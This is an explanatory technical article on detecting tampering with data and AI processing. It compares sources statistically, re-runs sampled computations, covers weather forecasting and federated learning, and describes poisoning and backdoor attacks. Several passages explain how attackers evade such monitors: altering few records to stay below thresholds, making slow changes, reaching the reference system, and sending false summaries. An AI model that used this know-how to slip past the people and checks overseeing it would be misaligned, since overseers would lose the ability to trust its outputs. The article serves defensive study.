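# Statistical monitoring for manipulated data and manipulated model processing: comparing sources and re-running samples

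## What is watched, who might tamper with it, and how a statistical test decides

Statistical monitoring for tampering uses statistical tests to find out whether someone has altered the data entering an AI system or the computation the system performs on those data. An organisation needs such monitoring whenever it runs a system on data it did not collect itself, such as readings from other people's sensors or records from partner hospitals. Anything that supplies such data, whether a sensor, a device, a site or a whole organisation, is called a source.

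The organisation can check for manipulation in two ways. In federated monitoring, it compares data from different sources, or summaries of those data, and looks for a source that differs from the rest. In parallel monitoring, it re-runs a random sample of the processing on a second system that it trusts, called the reference system, and compares the results.

### From a thermometer to a forecast

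Weather forecasting is a good case to follow from end to end because its data come from many different parties. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) attacked GenCast, a Google AI forecasting model, and described how the data reach it.

Land stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and satellites take the measurements, with satellites supplying close to 90 percent of the data. The measurements rarely line up with the model's grid, so data assimilation estimates the state of the atmosphere at each grid point. The estimate has to fit both the nearby observations and a short forecast from earlier states. GenCast then takes the two latest grid states, starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps until a prediction of the next state remains. Feeding that prediction back in extends the forecast. Because the starting noise is random, repeated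 runs differ, and their spread indicates how uncertain the forecast is. Warning systems, airports and power companies act on the forecasts.

Someone could interfere at any of these steps. For satellites alone, Imgrund and colleagues list sabotage by insiders, tampering with transmissions, break-ins at ground stations and weaknesses in the satellite's own systems, and add that an operator might falsify its own data to harm another country. Later in the process, an attacker might alter the assimilated grid, the training of the model, the program that runs it, or the forecast as it is distributed. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on machine learning partly by what the attacker controls: the training data, their labels, the model's parameters, the input data when the model is used, the source code, or only the queries they send to the model.

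The crudest form of data tampering may already have happened. On the evening of 15 April 2026, the thermometer at Paris Charles de Gaulle airport rose from 16.9 to 21.9 °C in twelve minutes, according to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*. A similar jump had occurred nine days earlier. Each jump set that day's high, and gamblers on the prediction market Polymarket had bet about $1.4 million on the two highs. Météo-France, the national weather service, filed a police complaint alleging tampering.

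### What each design covers

In federated monitoring, every source sends its readings, or a summary of them, to a central monitor, which computes how far each source lies from the others and flags any source beyond a set limit. *Distributed Monitoring for Data Distribution Shifts in Edge-ML Fraud Detection* (Karayanni, Shahla and Hsiao, 2024) describes a system in which each smartphone keeps a compressed sketch of the payments it has handled and sends only the sketch to a server. The server merges the sketches and computes the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the new data and that of the training data. On data without a shift, compression changed the statistic by a median of less than 0.004, well below the 0.03 to 0.05 above which analysts usually infer a real change. The server pools the sketches because the system was designed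 to detect changes in customers' habits. To detect tampering, it would have to keep them separate, since a few manipulated phones among thousands would have little effect on the pooled statistic.

*FedEDAuth* (2026), a method for groups of organisations that jointly train a model to spot counterfeit computer chips, does keep its sources apart. In its experiments, 5 of 50 sources were compromised, meaning that the attacker controlled what they reported. The method ranked those five as the most suspicious in every trial and flagged no honest source. The problem was easy, because each compromised source had put a scratch pattern on every image it held. The paper warns that the margin between compromised and honest sources could narrow where honest sources differ more from one another.

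In parallel monitoring, the operator stores the inputs of each run and its random seed, the number that fixes the run's random choices. The operator then selects some of the runs unpredictably, repeats them on the reference system and compares the outputs. *DiFR* (2025) applies this idea to language models by comparing the text from a provider's system with what a trusted copy of the model predicts under the same seed. From 300 tokens (word fragments) of output, it could tell almost without error whether the provider had swapped in a lower-precision version of the model, even though re-runs of the unaltered model also differ slightly because of numerical noise.

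For the weather example the division of labour looks like this.

| Point of attack | Comparing sources | Re-running a sample |
|---|---|---|
| The instrument | Can reveal it, if other sources measure something related | Cannot reveal it: the reference system receives the same false reading |
| The link to the forecasting centre | Can reveal it, on the same condition | Cannot reveal it, unless the reference system gets its own copy from the source |
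| Data assimilation | Cannot reveal it | Can reveal it, if the re-run starts from the raw observations |
| Training of the model | Only where sources take part in the training | Can reveal it, if the operator logged the training and can repeat it |
| The forecast run | Cannot reveal it | Can reveal it |
| Delivery of the forecast | Cannot reveal it | Can reveal it, if the comparison uses the forecast that users received |

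A heated thermometer therefore passes straight through parallel monitoring. Both systems compute the same correct forecast from the same wrong number.

### Federated learning

Much of the research on comparing sources comes from federated learning, a way of training one shared model while the raw data stay where they are. In the cycle described in *Towards Resilient Artificial Intelligence* (Eigner, Eresheim and colleagues, 2021), a central server sends the current model to all participants, called clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns the result. The difference between the returned model and the one it received is its model update. The server merges the returned models, for instance by averaging them, and sends out the new version for the next round. Hospitals can build a joint diagnostic model this way without sharing patient records. But the server never inspects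 the data, so a compromised source can train on false data or invent its update. Both are forms of poisoning, the corruption of training data or updates so that the finished model misbehaves. The server can compare only the updates. Federated monitoring is a broader idea that works just as well without joint training, for example on plain thermometer readings.

### The attacker's resources

Money is a poor measure of what an attacker can do against a monitor. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, reports that poisoning one large web dataset can cost as little as 60 dollars. Such datasets are lists of links, and some of the links lead to expired domains, which anyone can buy and fill with different content. Four other resources matter more than money.

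The first thing to establish is what share of the sources the attacker controls, because a comparison among sources takes the majority as its standard. Simply counting sources can mislead, because some supply far more data than others. The airport thermometer is one instrument among a great many, whereas the operator of a satellite fleet supplies a large part of the model's data. Imgrund and colleagues count 49 weather satellites run by US agencies, 14 by European ones and 3 by Chinese ones. Their attack altered less than 0.1 percent of the measurements, a smaller fraction than a single polar-orbiting satellite contributes, and made GenCast predict hurricanes and heat waves that were not coming.

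Attackers also differ in what they know. NIST distinguishes white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the system, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows almost nothing, with grey-box attacks in between. An attacker can know the model without knowing how it is monitored, or the reverse. An adaptive attacker knows the monitor's test and picks a manipulation that will pass it. The GenCast attack needed full knowledge of the model, which is realistic as long as the leading weather models are public. Without that knowledge, the attacker would have to learn by trial and error, and a thousand trials would take about 500 days on a system that issues a forecast every twelve hours.

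That figure already accounts for the attacker's need for patience. Forecasts are renewed constantly, so an attacker who wants to influence a decision must keep the manipulation going until someone makes that decision. Imgrund and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that a patient attacker could also hide the manipulation by spreading smaller changes over a longer period.

The last resource is access to the reference system. An attacker can evade detection by re-runs if they can alter both systems in the same way or learn in advance which runs the operator will repeat.

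A well-resourced attacker, as the term is used here, controls many sources or a few with great weight, knows the test and its threshold, can spend months on small changes, and can reach the reference system or the list of runs to repeat. Few attackers will have all four advantages. Someone who heats a thermometer controls one source and has an evening to work with. A state with its own satellites, a copy of the public model and no deadline has the first three, but would need an insider to reach the reference system or the list of runs. The GenCast attack, in its authors' judgement, is probably beyond ordinary cybercriminals and suits states and others with similar means.

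### How a test decides

Suppose that a monitor compares one station's evening temperature with the median of its neighbours. On honest days, let the difference $X$ follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1 °C. (The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.)

The null hypothesis is the assumption that nothing is wrong, so that $X$ comes from the honest distribution $P$:

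$$H_0: X \sim P$$

The operator chooses a threshold $c$ and flags the station whenever

$$X > c$$

Honest stations sometimes exceed the threshold by chance. The probability of that is the false alarm rate:

$$\alpha = \Pr(X > c \mid X \sim P)$$

With $c$ at 2.33 °C, $\alpha$ is 1 percent. Now let someone manipulate the station, so that $X$ follows another distribution, $Q$. The probability that the test flags the manipulation is its power:

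$$\text{power} = \Pr(X > c \mid X \sim Q)$$

The power is 99.6 percent if the attacker adds 5 °C, but only 9 percent if he adds 1 °C, so a test's power should be stated for a specific manipulation. Imgrund and colleagues measured the power of a test for excess noise in the weather data, generously assuming that the defender knows the natural noise exactly. The power exceeded 95 percent in five of six cases against two older attack methods. Against their own attack method, it was about 3 percent for wind and temperature and 0.2 percent for rain.

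Two further quantities describe the manipulation itself, whatever the test. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event $A$:

$$TV(P,Q) = \max_A |P(A) - Q(A)|$$

The distance runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). It is 0.38 for the shift of 1 °C and 0.99 for 5 °C. Flagging a reading is an event, so the power of any test on a single reading can exceed its false alarm rate by at most this distance.

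KL divergence, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average evidence that one observation gives for the manipulated distribution over the honest one, when the data really are manipulated:

$$D(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_x Q(x) \ln \frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

(For continuous readings, an integral replaces the sum.) The measure adds up over independent observations. A shift of 1 °C yields 0.5 units a day and a shift of 5 °C yields 12.5, so 25 days of the small shift leave as much evidence as one day of the large one. A patient attacker counts on the monitor judging each day separately and so ignoring this accumulated evidence.

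### Ten false alarms a day

One station at a 1 percent false alarm rate is no burden. A thousand stations, each tested once a day, produce on average

$$1000 \times 0.01 = 10$$

false alarms a day, or about 3,650 a year. The average holds even when the stations' errors move together; in that case the alarms arrive in clumps, with quiet weeks and terrible mornings. If one station really is compromised and its reading is 5 °C too high, the staff will find about eleven flags on the desk, ten of them worthless.

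The operator can reduce false alarms by setting a stricter threshold. At a false alarm rate of 0.01 percent, the same network gives one false alarm every ten days, which a small team can handle. In the example above, this raises the threshold from 2.33 to 3.72 °C. The power against the 5 °C jump drops only from 99.6 to 90 percent, but the power against the 1 °C shift drops from 9 to 0.3 percent, so the monitor misses almost all manipulations that small. These figures are optimistic because they assume that all honest stations behave alike, while a station on a hill differs from its neighbours every day.

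### How many re-runs are enough

Parallel monitoring has its own basic sum. Suppose that an attacker has altered a fraction $f$ of all items (forecasts, transactions, answers), and that a re-run always exposes an altered item. One random check misses with probability $1-f$. If the checks are independent, $n$ of them all miss with probability $(1-f)^n$, so the probability of finding at least one altered item is

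$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

With $f$ at 1 percent and $n$ at 300, this comes to about 95 percent. In general, the number of samples needed for 95 percent confidence is about 3 divided by the altered fraction. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which applies spot checks to AI services whose inner workings are secret, gives an example in which an attacker has altered 100 out of 1,000 blocks of computation. Checking ten of the 1,000 finds the tampering with a probability of about 65 percent.

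The total number of items does not appear in the formula. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a scheme for auditing language-model providers, relies on this, because a few thousand checks add almost nothing to the work of serving billions of daily requests. It also accounts for checks that miss bad answers. If the provider cheats on 10 percent of requests and a check detects only 1 percent of the bad answers, the effective fraction is 0.1 percent, and 95 percent confidence takes about 3,000 checks.

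Rare alterations require much larger samples. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) gives the example of a language model with 7 billion parameters, whose stored file divides into about 27 million units. If an attacker has changed only 100 of them, a checker needs roughly 810,000 random units for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If only one unit is altered, the chance of finding it equals the share of units checked, so reaching 95 percent means checking 95 percent of the file. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which verifies sampled pieces of a language model's computation, reports a measured example in which drawing three pieces from 161 gives a 1.863 percent chance of hitting the one that is wrong. The same formula applies to repeated independent audits, and about 160 of them would give a 95 percent chance of detection, provided that the attacker repeats the alteration every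 time.

Random re-runs expose repeated tampering well but often miss a single, well-chosen act. An attacker on a weather service may care about only one forecast, the one that decides whether a city evacuates, and has no reason to tamper with any other. If the service issues two forecasts a day, or 730 a year, and the operator re-runs a generous 300 of them, the chance of catching that one is 41 percent. The re-run must also finish before people act on the forecast.

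### A difference is not an intention

Everything so far concerns whether data or results differ from what honest operation would produce. A broken sensor's readings also differ, so a test is statistically correct to flag them, but the flag doesn't prove tampering. The ten daily false alarms above came from working stations, and flags from faulty stations would add to that number.

Data can also change without any fault because the world has changed, which engineers call drift. *AI Data Security* mentions an upstream supplier that switches from miles to kilometres, and a merger that gives staff new patterns of data access that look like an intrusion. *Privacy Preserving Machine Learning Workflow* (2026) proposes detecting sources whose model updates differ from the others' and dropping them from the training round. It acknowledges that the same signal covers deliberate attackers and participants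 with labelling errors or changed data. Dropping either kind protects the model, but a hospital that bought a different scanner may be excluded along with the attackers, even though its patients may be the ones the model most needs to learn from.

Re-runs have the same weakness. *SciCheck* (2026), which verifies the training of a model by repeating randomly chosen segments of it, raised false alarms in 3 percent of spot checks on one type of neural network, because the graphics chips did not reproduce the calculation bit for bit. The problem is worse if the second system is a different model. Imgrund and colleagues consider checking an AI forecast of a hurricane against a traditional physics-based forecast, but point out that a conflict between the two would not show an attack, since the AI model often predicts extreme events earlier and more accurately.

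*AI Data Security* offers a rule of thumb that gradual change suggests drift, while abrupt and dramatic change suggests an attacker. This is a reasonable way to decide which alarm to look at first, but not a reliable way to decide what happened. A harmless change can happen overnight, like the switch from miles to kilometres in the same document, and an attacker who has read the document will make changes slowly.

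In the Paris case, people inferred the likely motive from facts that a test of the temperature data would not include. After the first jump, members of a French weather forum considered user error, according to The Spokesman-Review's *France investigates temperature spikes that led to big payouts on Polymarket*. After the second, they noticed the unusual bets. Humidity at the station had also dropped sharply at about the same time on 15 April, which fits a heat source beside the sensor, though an instrument fault might also cause it. Météo-France sent technicians to inspect the station before going to the police. When Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim (2026) reported the complaint for CNN in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, nobody had yet confirmed what made the temperature reading rise.

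## Comparing the data of many sources

To compare its sources, an operator needs a summary of each source's data, a reference to compare it with, a measure of the distance between the two, and a threshold above which the distance counts as suspicious.

### From records to a flag

The server often has to work without the raw records. Privacy law may forbid a hospital to send them, and companies may want to keep information from competitors. *Data Distribution Shifts in (Industrial) Federated Learning as a Privacy Issue* (Brunner and Montuoro, 2024) describes competing manufacturers that train a joint model. A change in one firm's data may show its rivals that it has started to make a new product, and when. Each source therefore computes a summary of its data and sends only that.

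The simplest summary is a histogram, which gives the share of records in each range of values. Moments, such as means and variances, are shorter. *FLUX* (Fenoglio, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) uses moments to find groups of sources with similar data. Each source passes its records through a shared neural network, compresses the output to ten numbers per record, and reports the mean and variance of each number, once over all records and once for each label. With ten possible labels, each source reports 220 numbers. Images and text call for embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes so that similar items get similar lists. In *FedEDAuth*, the method for detecting counterfeit chips, each source sends one embedding per image. A shared model's confidence scores can also serve as a summary. Lipton and colleagues proposed this in 2018, and it was among the most effective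 methods in a later comparison, which Brunner and Montuoro cite.

The monitor cannot test what the summary leaves out. If a source reports only one mean and one variance, an attacker can replace its data with any other data that has the same mean and variance.

Next, the server builds the reference, normally from the summaries of every source except the one under test, because a large source would otherwise be compared partly with itself. The server then computes the distance and applies the threshold.

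The threshold has to allow for the number of sources, because false alarms add up across tests. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the rate that the operator can accept for the whole round by the number of tests. For 50 sources and a rate of 5 percent per round, each test gets

$$\frac{0.05}{50} = 0.001$$

The chance of any false alarm in the round then stays at or below 5 percent, even though overlapping references make the tests depend on one another.

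### Three distances and what each one misses

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, on which the fraud monitor of Karayanni and colleagues relies, has a simple formula. With $F_1(x)$ and $F_2(x)$ as the shares of records at or below the value $x$ in the two samples, it is

$$D = \max_x |F_1(x) - F_2(x)|$$

The statistic $D$ requires no assumption about the shape of the data, but it reflects only how many records have moved past some value, not how far they moved. Someone who falsifies 5 percent of a station's temperatures can shift $D$ by at most 0.05, whether the false readings are 2 degrees too high or 200. $D$ also covers only one quantity at a time. If an attacker swaps temperatures between days, the temperature column keeps the same distribution, even though each swapped temperature is now paired with the wrong humidity.

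Maximum mean discrepancy handles many quantities together. Bhope, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2025), in *Shift Happens*, apply it to embeddings. It rests on a kernel, a function that scores how similar two records are. They use

$$k(x,y) = e^{-\gamma \|x-y\|^2}$$

which equals 1 for identical records and approaches 0 for very different ones. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$, the discrepancy is

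$$\text{MMD}^2(P,Q) = E[k(x,x')] + E[k(y,y')] - 2E[k(x,y)]$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws from $P$, and $y$ and $y'$ are independent draws from $Q$. The first two terms are the average similarity within each sample, and the last is the average similarity across them. If the distributions are the same, the terms cancel.

The constant $\gamma$ sets the scale on which the measure compares records. Differences much smaller than this scale barely affect the measure. Records that differ by much more than this scale all score close to 0, so an extreme value adds only slightly more than a moderately wrong one. If the neural network's embeddings don't capture some feature of an image, they also won't reflect tampering with that feature.

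A transport distance does take account of how far records have moved. It is the least effort needed to turn one sample into the other, where effort grows with the share of records moved and with the distance each one travels. Chen and Lin (2025), in *Leveraging Optimal Transport for Distributed Two-Sample Testing*, give the general definition:

$$W_p(P,Q) = \left( \min_{\pi} \int d(x,y)^p \, d\pi(x,y) \right)^{1/p}$$

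Here $\pi$ is a plan that matches the records of one sample to those of the other, $d$ is the distance between two records, and $p$ sets how heavily large distances count. With $p=1$, raising 5 percent of temperatures by 2 °C gives a distance of 0.1 °C between the original and altered samples, and raising them by 200 °C gives 10 °C.

An attacker can still make many small changes while barely increasing the transport distance. The distance also depends on units, so a pressure in pascals will dominate a temperature in degrees unless the operator rescales both. When each record holds several quantities, the computing time grows with the cube of the sample size, and the number of records needed for a reliable estimate grows exponentially with the number of quantities.

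None of these distances can detect a change in the labels if they are computed only on the inputs. Suppose a source has 500 images of genuine chips and 500 of counterfeits, and an attacker swaps the labels on 50 of each. The images stay the same, so every distance between the image sets before and after the swap is zero. The histogram of labels doesn't change either. The swap is visible only within each class, because a tenth of the images labelled "genuine" now show counterfeits.

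In this case, the per-label means in *FLUX* would move by a tenth of the gap between the two classes, but only if the source reports labels along with inputs. Fenoglio and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot resolve such a difference for sources without labels. Bhope and colleagues exclude changes of this kind from their system because finding them usually takes labelled data or expert knowledge. Expert knowledge would also help to interpret the changes, since two honest hospitals may diagnose the same scan by different rules.

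### Fifty sources with a thousand records each

For two large samples of $n$ and $m$ records, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov threshold at a false alarm rate $\alpha$ is approximately

$$D_\alpha = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{2}{\alpha}} \cdot \sqrt{\frac{n+m}{nm}}$$

Suppose the server tests each of 50 sources at the corrected level of 0.001, using 1,000 records from the source and 1,000 drawn from the others. The threshold is then about 0.087, compared with 0.061 without the correction.

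An attacker who alters 5 percent of one source's records moves the statistic by at most 0.05 and usually goes undetected. The alarm threshold is 0.087, but two unaltered samples of this size already differ by 0.039 on average, so a change smaller than 0.087 can sometimes set off the alarm. Even the crudest change, turning the 50 lowest readings into the 50 highest, sets it off only about one time in four.

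Comparing the source with all 49,000 records from the other sources lowers the threshold to 0.062, and the test then catches the crude version about three-quarters of the time. Adding more reference records would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the source's own thousand records.

With 10,000 records in each sample, the threshold drops to about 0.028, and the crude 5 percent change has practically no chance of passing. The attacker must now keep the change to about 1 percent, which the test detects roughly one time in twenty. Larger samples reduce the fraction of records that an attacker can alter unnoticed, but not the number. Here, 1 percent of 10,000 is 100 false records, twice as many as before.

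These thresholds show why a fixed rule of thumb is risky. The usual range of 0.03 to 0.05 is safe for the tests of Karayanni and colleagues, which used 100,000 to 500,000 transactions at a time, but honest samples of 1,000 fall in that range by chance. At 500,000 records, a threshold based on chance alone would be too low. The corrected threshold would be about 0.004, but the error from compressing the data on the phones reached almost 0.006.

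Testing more quantities also reduces statistical power. If each source reports 20 quantities, the server runs 1,000 tests per round, and the same correction raises the threshold for samples of 1,000 from 0.087 to 0.103. The correction does not account for repeated rounds, so a 5 percent risk of a false alarm in each daily round still allows about 18 false alarms a year.

Compromised sources can also distort the reference. Suppose 5 of the 50 sources are compromised, with every record altered, and the server compares each source with the pooled data of the others. For an honest source, 5 of the 49 sources in the pool are compromised, which can shift the pool by 0.10. That exceeds the threshold of 0.087, so the monitor may start to flag honest sources in large numbers. The compromised sources differ from their pools by much more, up to 0.92, but an operator who sees all 50 sources flagged may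 conclude that the monitor is broken. A better reference is the median, at each value $x$, of the other sources' cumulative shares. A few extreme sources barely move the median, though it fails once the attacker controls most of the sources.

### What the tests have detected

Chen and Lin combined the evidence from many sources into one test. Each source $k$ has an earlier sample $P^k$ and a later sample $Q^k$ and computes the transport distance between them. The server forms the weighted average of the squares, which they call the integrated transportation distance:

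$$\text{ITD}^2 = \sum_{k} w_k \, W_2(P^k, Q^k)^2$$

The weights $w_k$ sum to 1 and reflect the amount of data at each source. To set the threshold, each source pools its two samples, splits the records at random into two new ones, and computes the distance again. Any distance that remains is due to chance. In the experiments, every source did this 100 times, and the records never left the sources. The server then picked one of these distances per source and averaged them, repeated this 1,000 times, and set the threshold at the value that 5 percent of the averages exceeded.

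In simulations with 250 records per sample, the test's false alarm rate was between 3 and 9 percent, roughly the scatter expected around 5 percent from 200 repetitions. The test detected small changes in the mean or spread of bell-shaped data almost every time. It was less reliable on skewed data. With two quantities per record, it detected a changed spread in about 55 percent of runs with one source and 75 percent with ten.

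In a second experiment, each of ten sources started with images of a single handwritten digit, and a tenth of the later images were drawn from all digits. Tests on individual sources detected the change in between 2.5 percent of runs (for the source with fives) and 94.5 percent (for the source with ones). The combined test detected it in 63.5 percent. When a fifth of the later images came from all digits, the combined test detected the change in every run, while the best single-source test detected it in 95.5 percent.

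Pooling helps most when every source has changed, as all ten had in this experiment. But at the lower level of mixing, testing the source with ones alone worked better than pooling all ten. If someone had tampered with only that source, the nine unchanged sources would have diluted the signal further. A monitor for tampering should therefore test each source's distance separately, at a corrected threshold, and reserve the average for attacks or changes that affect many sources at once.

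Chen and Lin also ran the test on daily air pollution in 313 Chinese cities, comparing the last four months of 2015 with the same months of 2016. The statistic was 458, above the threshold of 191. They interpreted this as a difference in air quality, though falsified readings could produce the same result. The threshold may be too low, because shuffling treats the days as interchangeable, but pollution on one day resembles pollution on the day before.

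*FedEDAuth* takes its reference from elsewhere. An independent authority, such as a chip-testing laboratory, keeps a set of trusted images, and an authentication server compares each source's embeddings with the embeddings of those images, label by label. It computes three quantities for source $i$. $F_i$ is the share of embeddings that lie further from the trusted average than, for example, 99 percent of trusted embeddings do. $M_i$ is the average shift of the class means. $C_i$ measures whether the source's embeddings form a tight cluster of their own, which happens when many images carry the same hidden mark. The suspicion score is a weighted sum:

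$$S_i = w_F F_i^{\,p} + w_M M_i + w_C C_i$$

The operator chooses the weights and the exponent $p$. The five compromised sources had values of $F_i$ near 1, so the ranking separated them cleanly.

The paper kept the number of compromised sources at 5 in 50 and varied the share of altered images within each one, testing 90, 70 and 50 percent. At 50 percent, one of the five began to overlap with the honest sources. The paper did not test what happens as the share of compromised sources approaches half. More compromised sources would not in themselves shift the reference, because the trusted images do not come from the sources, but this holds only as long as nobody tampers with the trusted set.

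The paper argues that weak poisoning matters little because averaging dilutes it. Even the full attack lowered an unprotected model's accuracy only from 94.47 to 93.01 percent. But overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because a counterfeiter needs the model to accept one particular type of fake chip, and a model can fail on that type while its overall accuracy hardly changes. The paper leaves for later work both swapped labels and attackers who know the test.

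The older fraud monitor of Karayanni and colleagues can keep separate sketches for groups of customers, for example by age or city, which would at least narrow down where a change has occurred. Karayanni and colleagues also point out that any comparison of whole distributions can miss changes in fraud, because fraudulent payments are so rare that criminals can change their methods completely without noticeably shifting the overall distribution.

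### Honest sources that look like attackers

In a hypothetical hospital network, 40 percent of patients are under 40 years old, but at one clinic, which serves a community of recent immigrants, 60 percent are. The expected Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic for age between the clinic and the network is then at least 0.20. That is more than twice the threshold of 0.087 and four times what an attacker can cause by altering 5 percent of the records. The monitor will flag the clinic in practically every round and miss the attacker in most. If flagged sources are excluded, the shared model loses the data of the clinic's patients.

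The null hypothesis that two sources have identical distributions is false for almost any two hospitals, so with enough data the test will flag even tiny differences between honest sources. The operator therefore has to base the threshold on how much honest sources normally differ. But if those differences reach 0.20, an attacker at an average clinic can alter close to a fifth of the records and stay within the limit.

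*Governance-Aware Federated Learning for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Janardhan, Karthick S and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a monitor acts against honest participants. A server scores each source on the fairness of its model, the stability of the model's explanations, how unusual its update is, and whether the source followed the rules. The server accepts the source, reduces its weight or excludes it for the round. In the simulation, ten sources jointly trained a model to predict from US census data who earns more than $50,000. The fairness measure was the gap between men and women in the share of people predicted to earn above that amount, with a limit of 0.10.

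In one scenario, bias was injected by removing 94 of the 117 records of high-earning women from each of two sources. These sources exceeded the limit in all 250 submissions (two sources, 25 rounds, five repetitions). However, the system also intervened in 99.76 percent of submissions when all sources were honest and had similar data, and raising the limit to 0.15 reduced this only to 98.80 percent. The finished model's gap was also nearly the same in both cases, at 0.175 with ten honest sources and 0.181 with the two biased ones. The fairness check had detected a flaw in the common model and attributed it to every participant.

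When the sources were honest but their data differed, the system intervened in about 76 percent of submissions. In the final round, it excluded 15 of 50 submissions and reduced the weight of another 26. The sources were artificial slices of one dataset, so the experiment cannot show which real communities would lose influence.

One remedy is to compare each source only with sources like it. *FLUX* clusters sources by their summaries, without needing the number of clusters in advance, and *GShield* (2025) uses clustering in a similar way to learn what honest model updates look like. A monitor would then compare an immigrant clinic with other immigrant clinics, if the network contains any. If it contains none, *FLUX* puts the clinic in a cluster of its own. That works well for training a suitable model for each cluster, which is the purpose of *FLUX*, but it leaves a monitor with nothing to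 compare the clinic with. Attackers can also exploit this remedy by giving several compromised sources the same false data, so that they form a cluster that looks like any other group of unusual sources.

The other remedy is to compare each source with its own history. In the system of Bhope and colleagues, a source compares the embeddings and label histogram from its latest period with those from the period before. The thresholds come from scores collected while the data was not shifting. An unusual clinic passes this test as long as it stays unusual in the same way, but a thermometer whose readings jump by 5 °C in twelve minutes fails.

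Comparing a source with its own history can also miss manipulation. If the source was compromised from the start, its baseline is false, and if its data changes slowly, the baseline shifts with it. Honest sources change too, so the comparison can raise false alarms. It helps to combine it with a comparison across similar sources, by checking whether one source has changed in a way that the others have not. This avoids flagging a clinic whose data changed because of a flu outbreak across its region.

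Waiting for repeated flags before excluding a source protects honest sources only when their anomalies are temporary. Janardhan and colleagues monitor a source after a single unusual update and exclude it only if the anomaly lasts for two rounds. An honest source that always differs from the others can still be excluded under this rule, and four of the 15 exclusions in the final round were for persistent anomalies.

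### Sources that lie in their summaries

The comparisons described so far depend on each source accurately summarizing the data it holds, whether or not that data has been altered. But each source computes its own summary, so a compromised source can describe clean data while using altered data. In the test by Chen and Lin, each source reports its own distance, so it could send a small number without having to invent a plausible summary. In *FedEDAuth*, a source could submit embeddings of untouched images and then train on altered ones. Bhope and colleagues propose that the server process the summaries inside protected hardware, which keeps them confidential but does not ensure that they are accurate.

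Crude manipulation may be detectable as a sudden change in a source's reports. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) tracks the loss, a measure of a model's error, that each source reports during training. All sources showed steady trends during a warm-up period. When the malicious source began to manipulate its reports, abrupt spikes appeared, and the server reduced that source's weight for several rounds. The method depends on this sudden change, so if a source reports false but smooth losses from the first round, the server has no honest trend to compare them with.

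Janardhan and colleagues tested the more direct approach of checking what sources claim. Two of their ten sources overstated their fairness and explanation scores by 0.25. In the full system, a verifier recomputed both scores for each submitted model on trusted data and treated a reported score as falsified if it differed from the recomputed one by more than 0.0241. The table shows the share of affected sources that each version of the system acted against in the final round. "Rule violations" refers to sources that submitted the wrong policy version and so failed the signature check. The mixed scenario contained one source of each kind, including one with biased data.

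| System | Malicious updates | Rule violations | False self-reports | Mixed | Processing per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3.8 ms |
| Averaging with an anomaly filter | 100% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 4.1 ms |
| All checks except verification | 100% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 4.5 ms |
| All checks with verification | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 173.7 ms |

Verification caught all 250 false reports over all rounds, while the same system without it caught none. Verification multiplies the computing time by about 39, but for a small model like this one it still takes less than a fifth of a second.

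The false scores were easy to catch because they were off by ten times the tolerance. An attacker who knows the tolerance could overstate the scores by 0.02 and pass. Tightening the tolerance would exclude more submissions from honest sources. The verifier already excluded 11 of the 50 final-round submissions from honest sources with differing data, because their reported scores did not match its own.

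Verification was also possible only because the claim concerned the submitted model, which the server had. A histogram of patients' ages describes records that the server has never seen. To check it, an auditor would have to visit the source or obtain a random sample of its records. Preferably, the source would first commit to a fixed set of records, for instance by sending a digital fingerprint of the whole file with the summary. Giving an auditor this access brings back some of the privacy problem that summaries were supposed to solve. The audit also establishes only that the summary matches the file, so it would not detect false readings logged by a heated thermometer.

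## Judging sources by the model updates they send

An attacker can lie in a summary without weakening its attack, but it achieves nothing by sending a harmless model update, because the update is what changes the shared model. The server already receives every update, and often nothing else, since the raw data stay at the source.

An update is a list of numbers, one for each model parameter. ResNet-18, an image-recognition network researchers often use for such tests, has about eleven million parameters.

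### What an update reveals

Training shifts a model's parameters to reduce the error on a source's own data, so the update carries traces of those data. Krauß and Dmitrienko (2023), in *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations*, note that others have used such traces to determine whether a given record was in the training data, infer general properties of the data, and partially reconstruct records.

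Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Sophisticated Poisoning Attacks with RL-based Aggregation in Federated Learning*, used reconstruction to detect attackers. Their server starts with random images and labels, computes the update they would produce, and adjusts the images until that update points in nearly the same direction as the one the source sent. It then converts the reconstructed images to embeddings and uses the maximum mean discrepancy to compare them with those from the source's earlier rounds and with the average of all sources. On handwritten digits, the reconstructions for honest sources stayed much the same from round to round, while those for attackers showed no regular pattern.

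Those attackers sent manipulated updates to ruin the model's accuracy. A source that trains normally on consistently false records would presumably produce a consistent reconstruction and pass the check. The method also weakens privacy, because a server that can rebuild approximate training images has obtained much of the information that federated learning was supposed to keep from it.

An attacker may want to plant a backdoor rather than ruin the model's accuracy. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, such as a white square in the corner of an image, and then gives the answer the attacker chose.

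### Rules that limit outliers

Some defences change how the server combines the updates so that no single source can shift the result far, without trying to identify which source is malicious.

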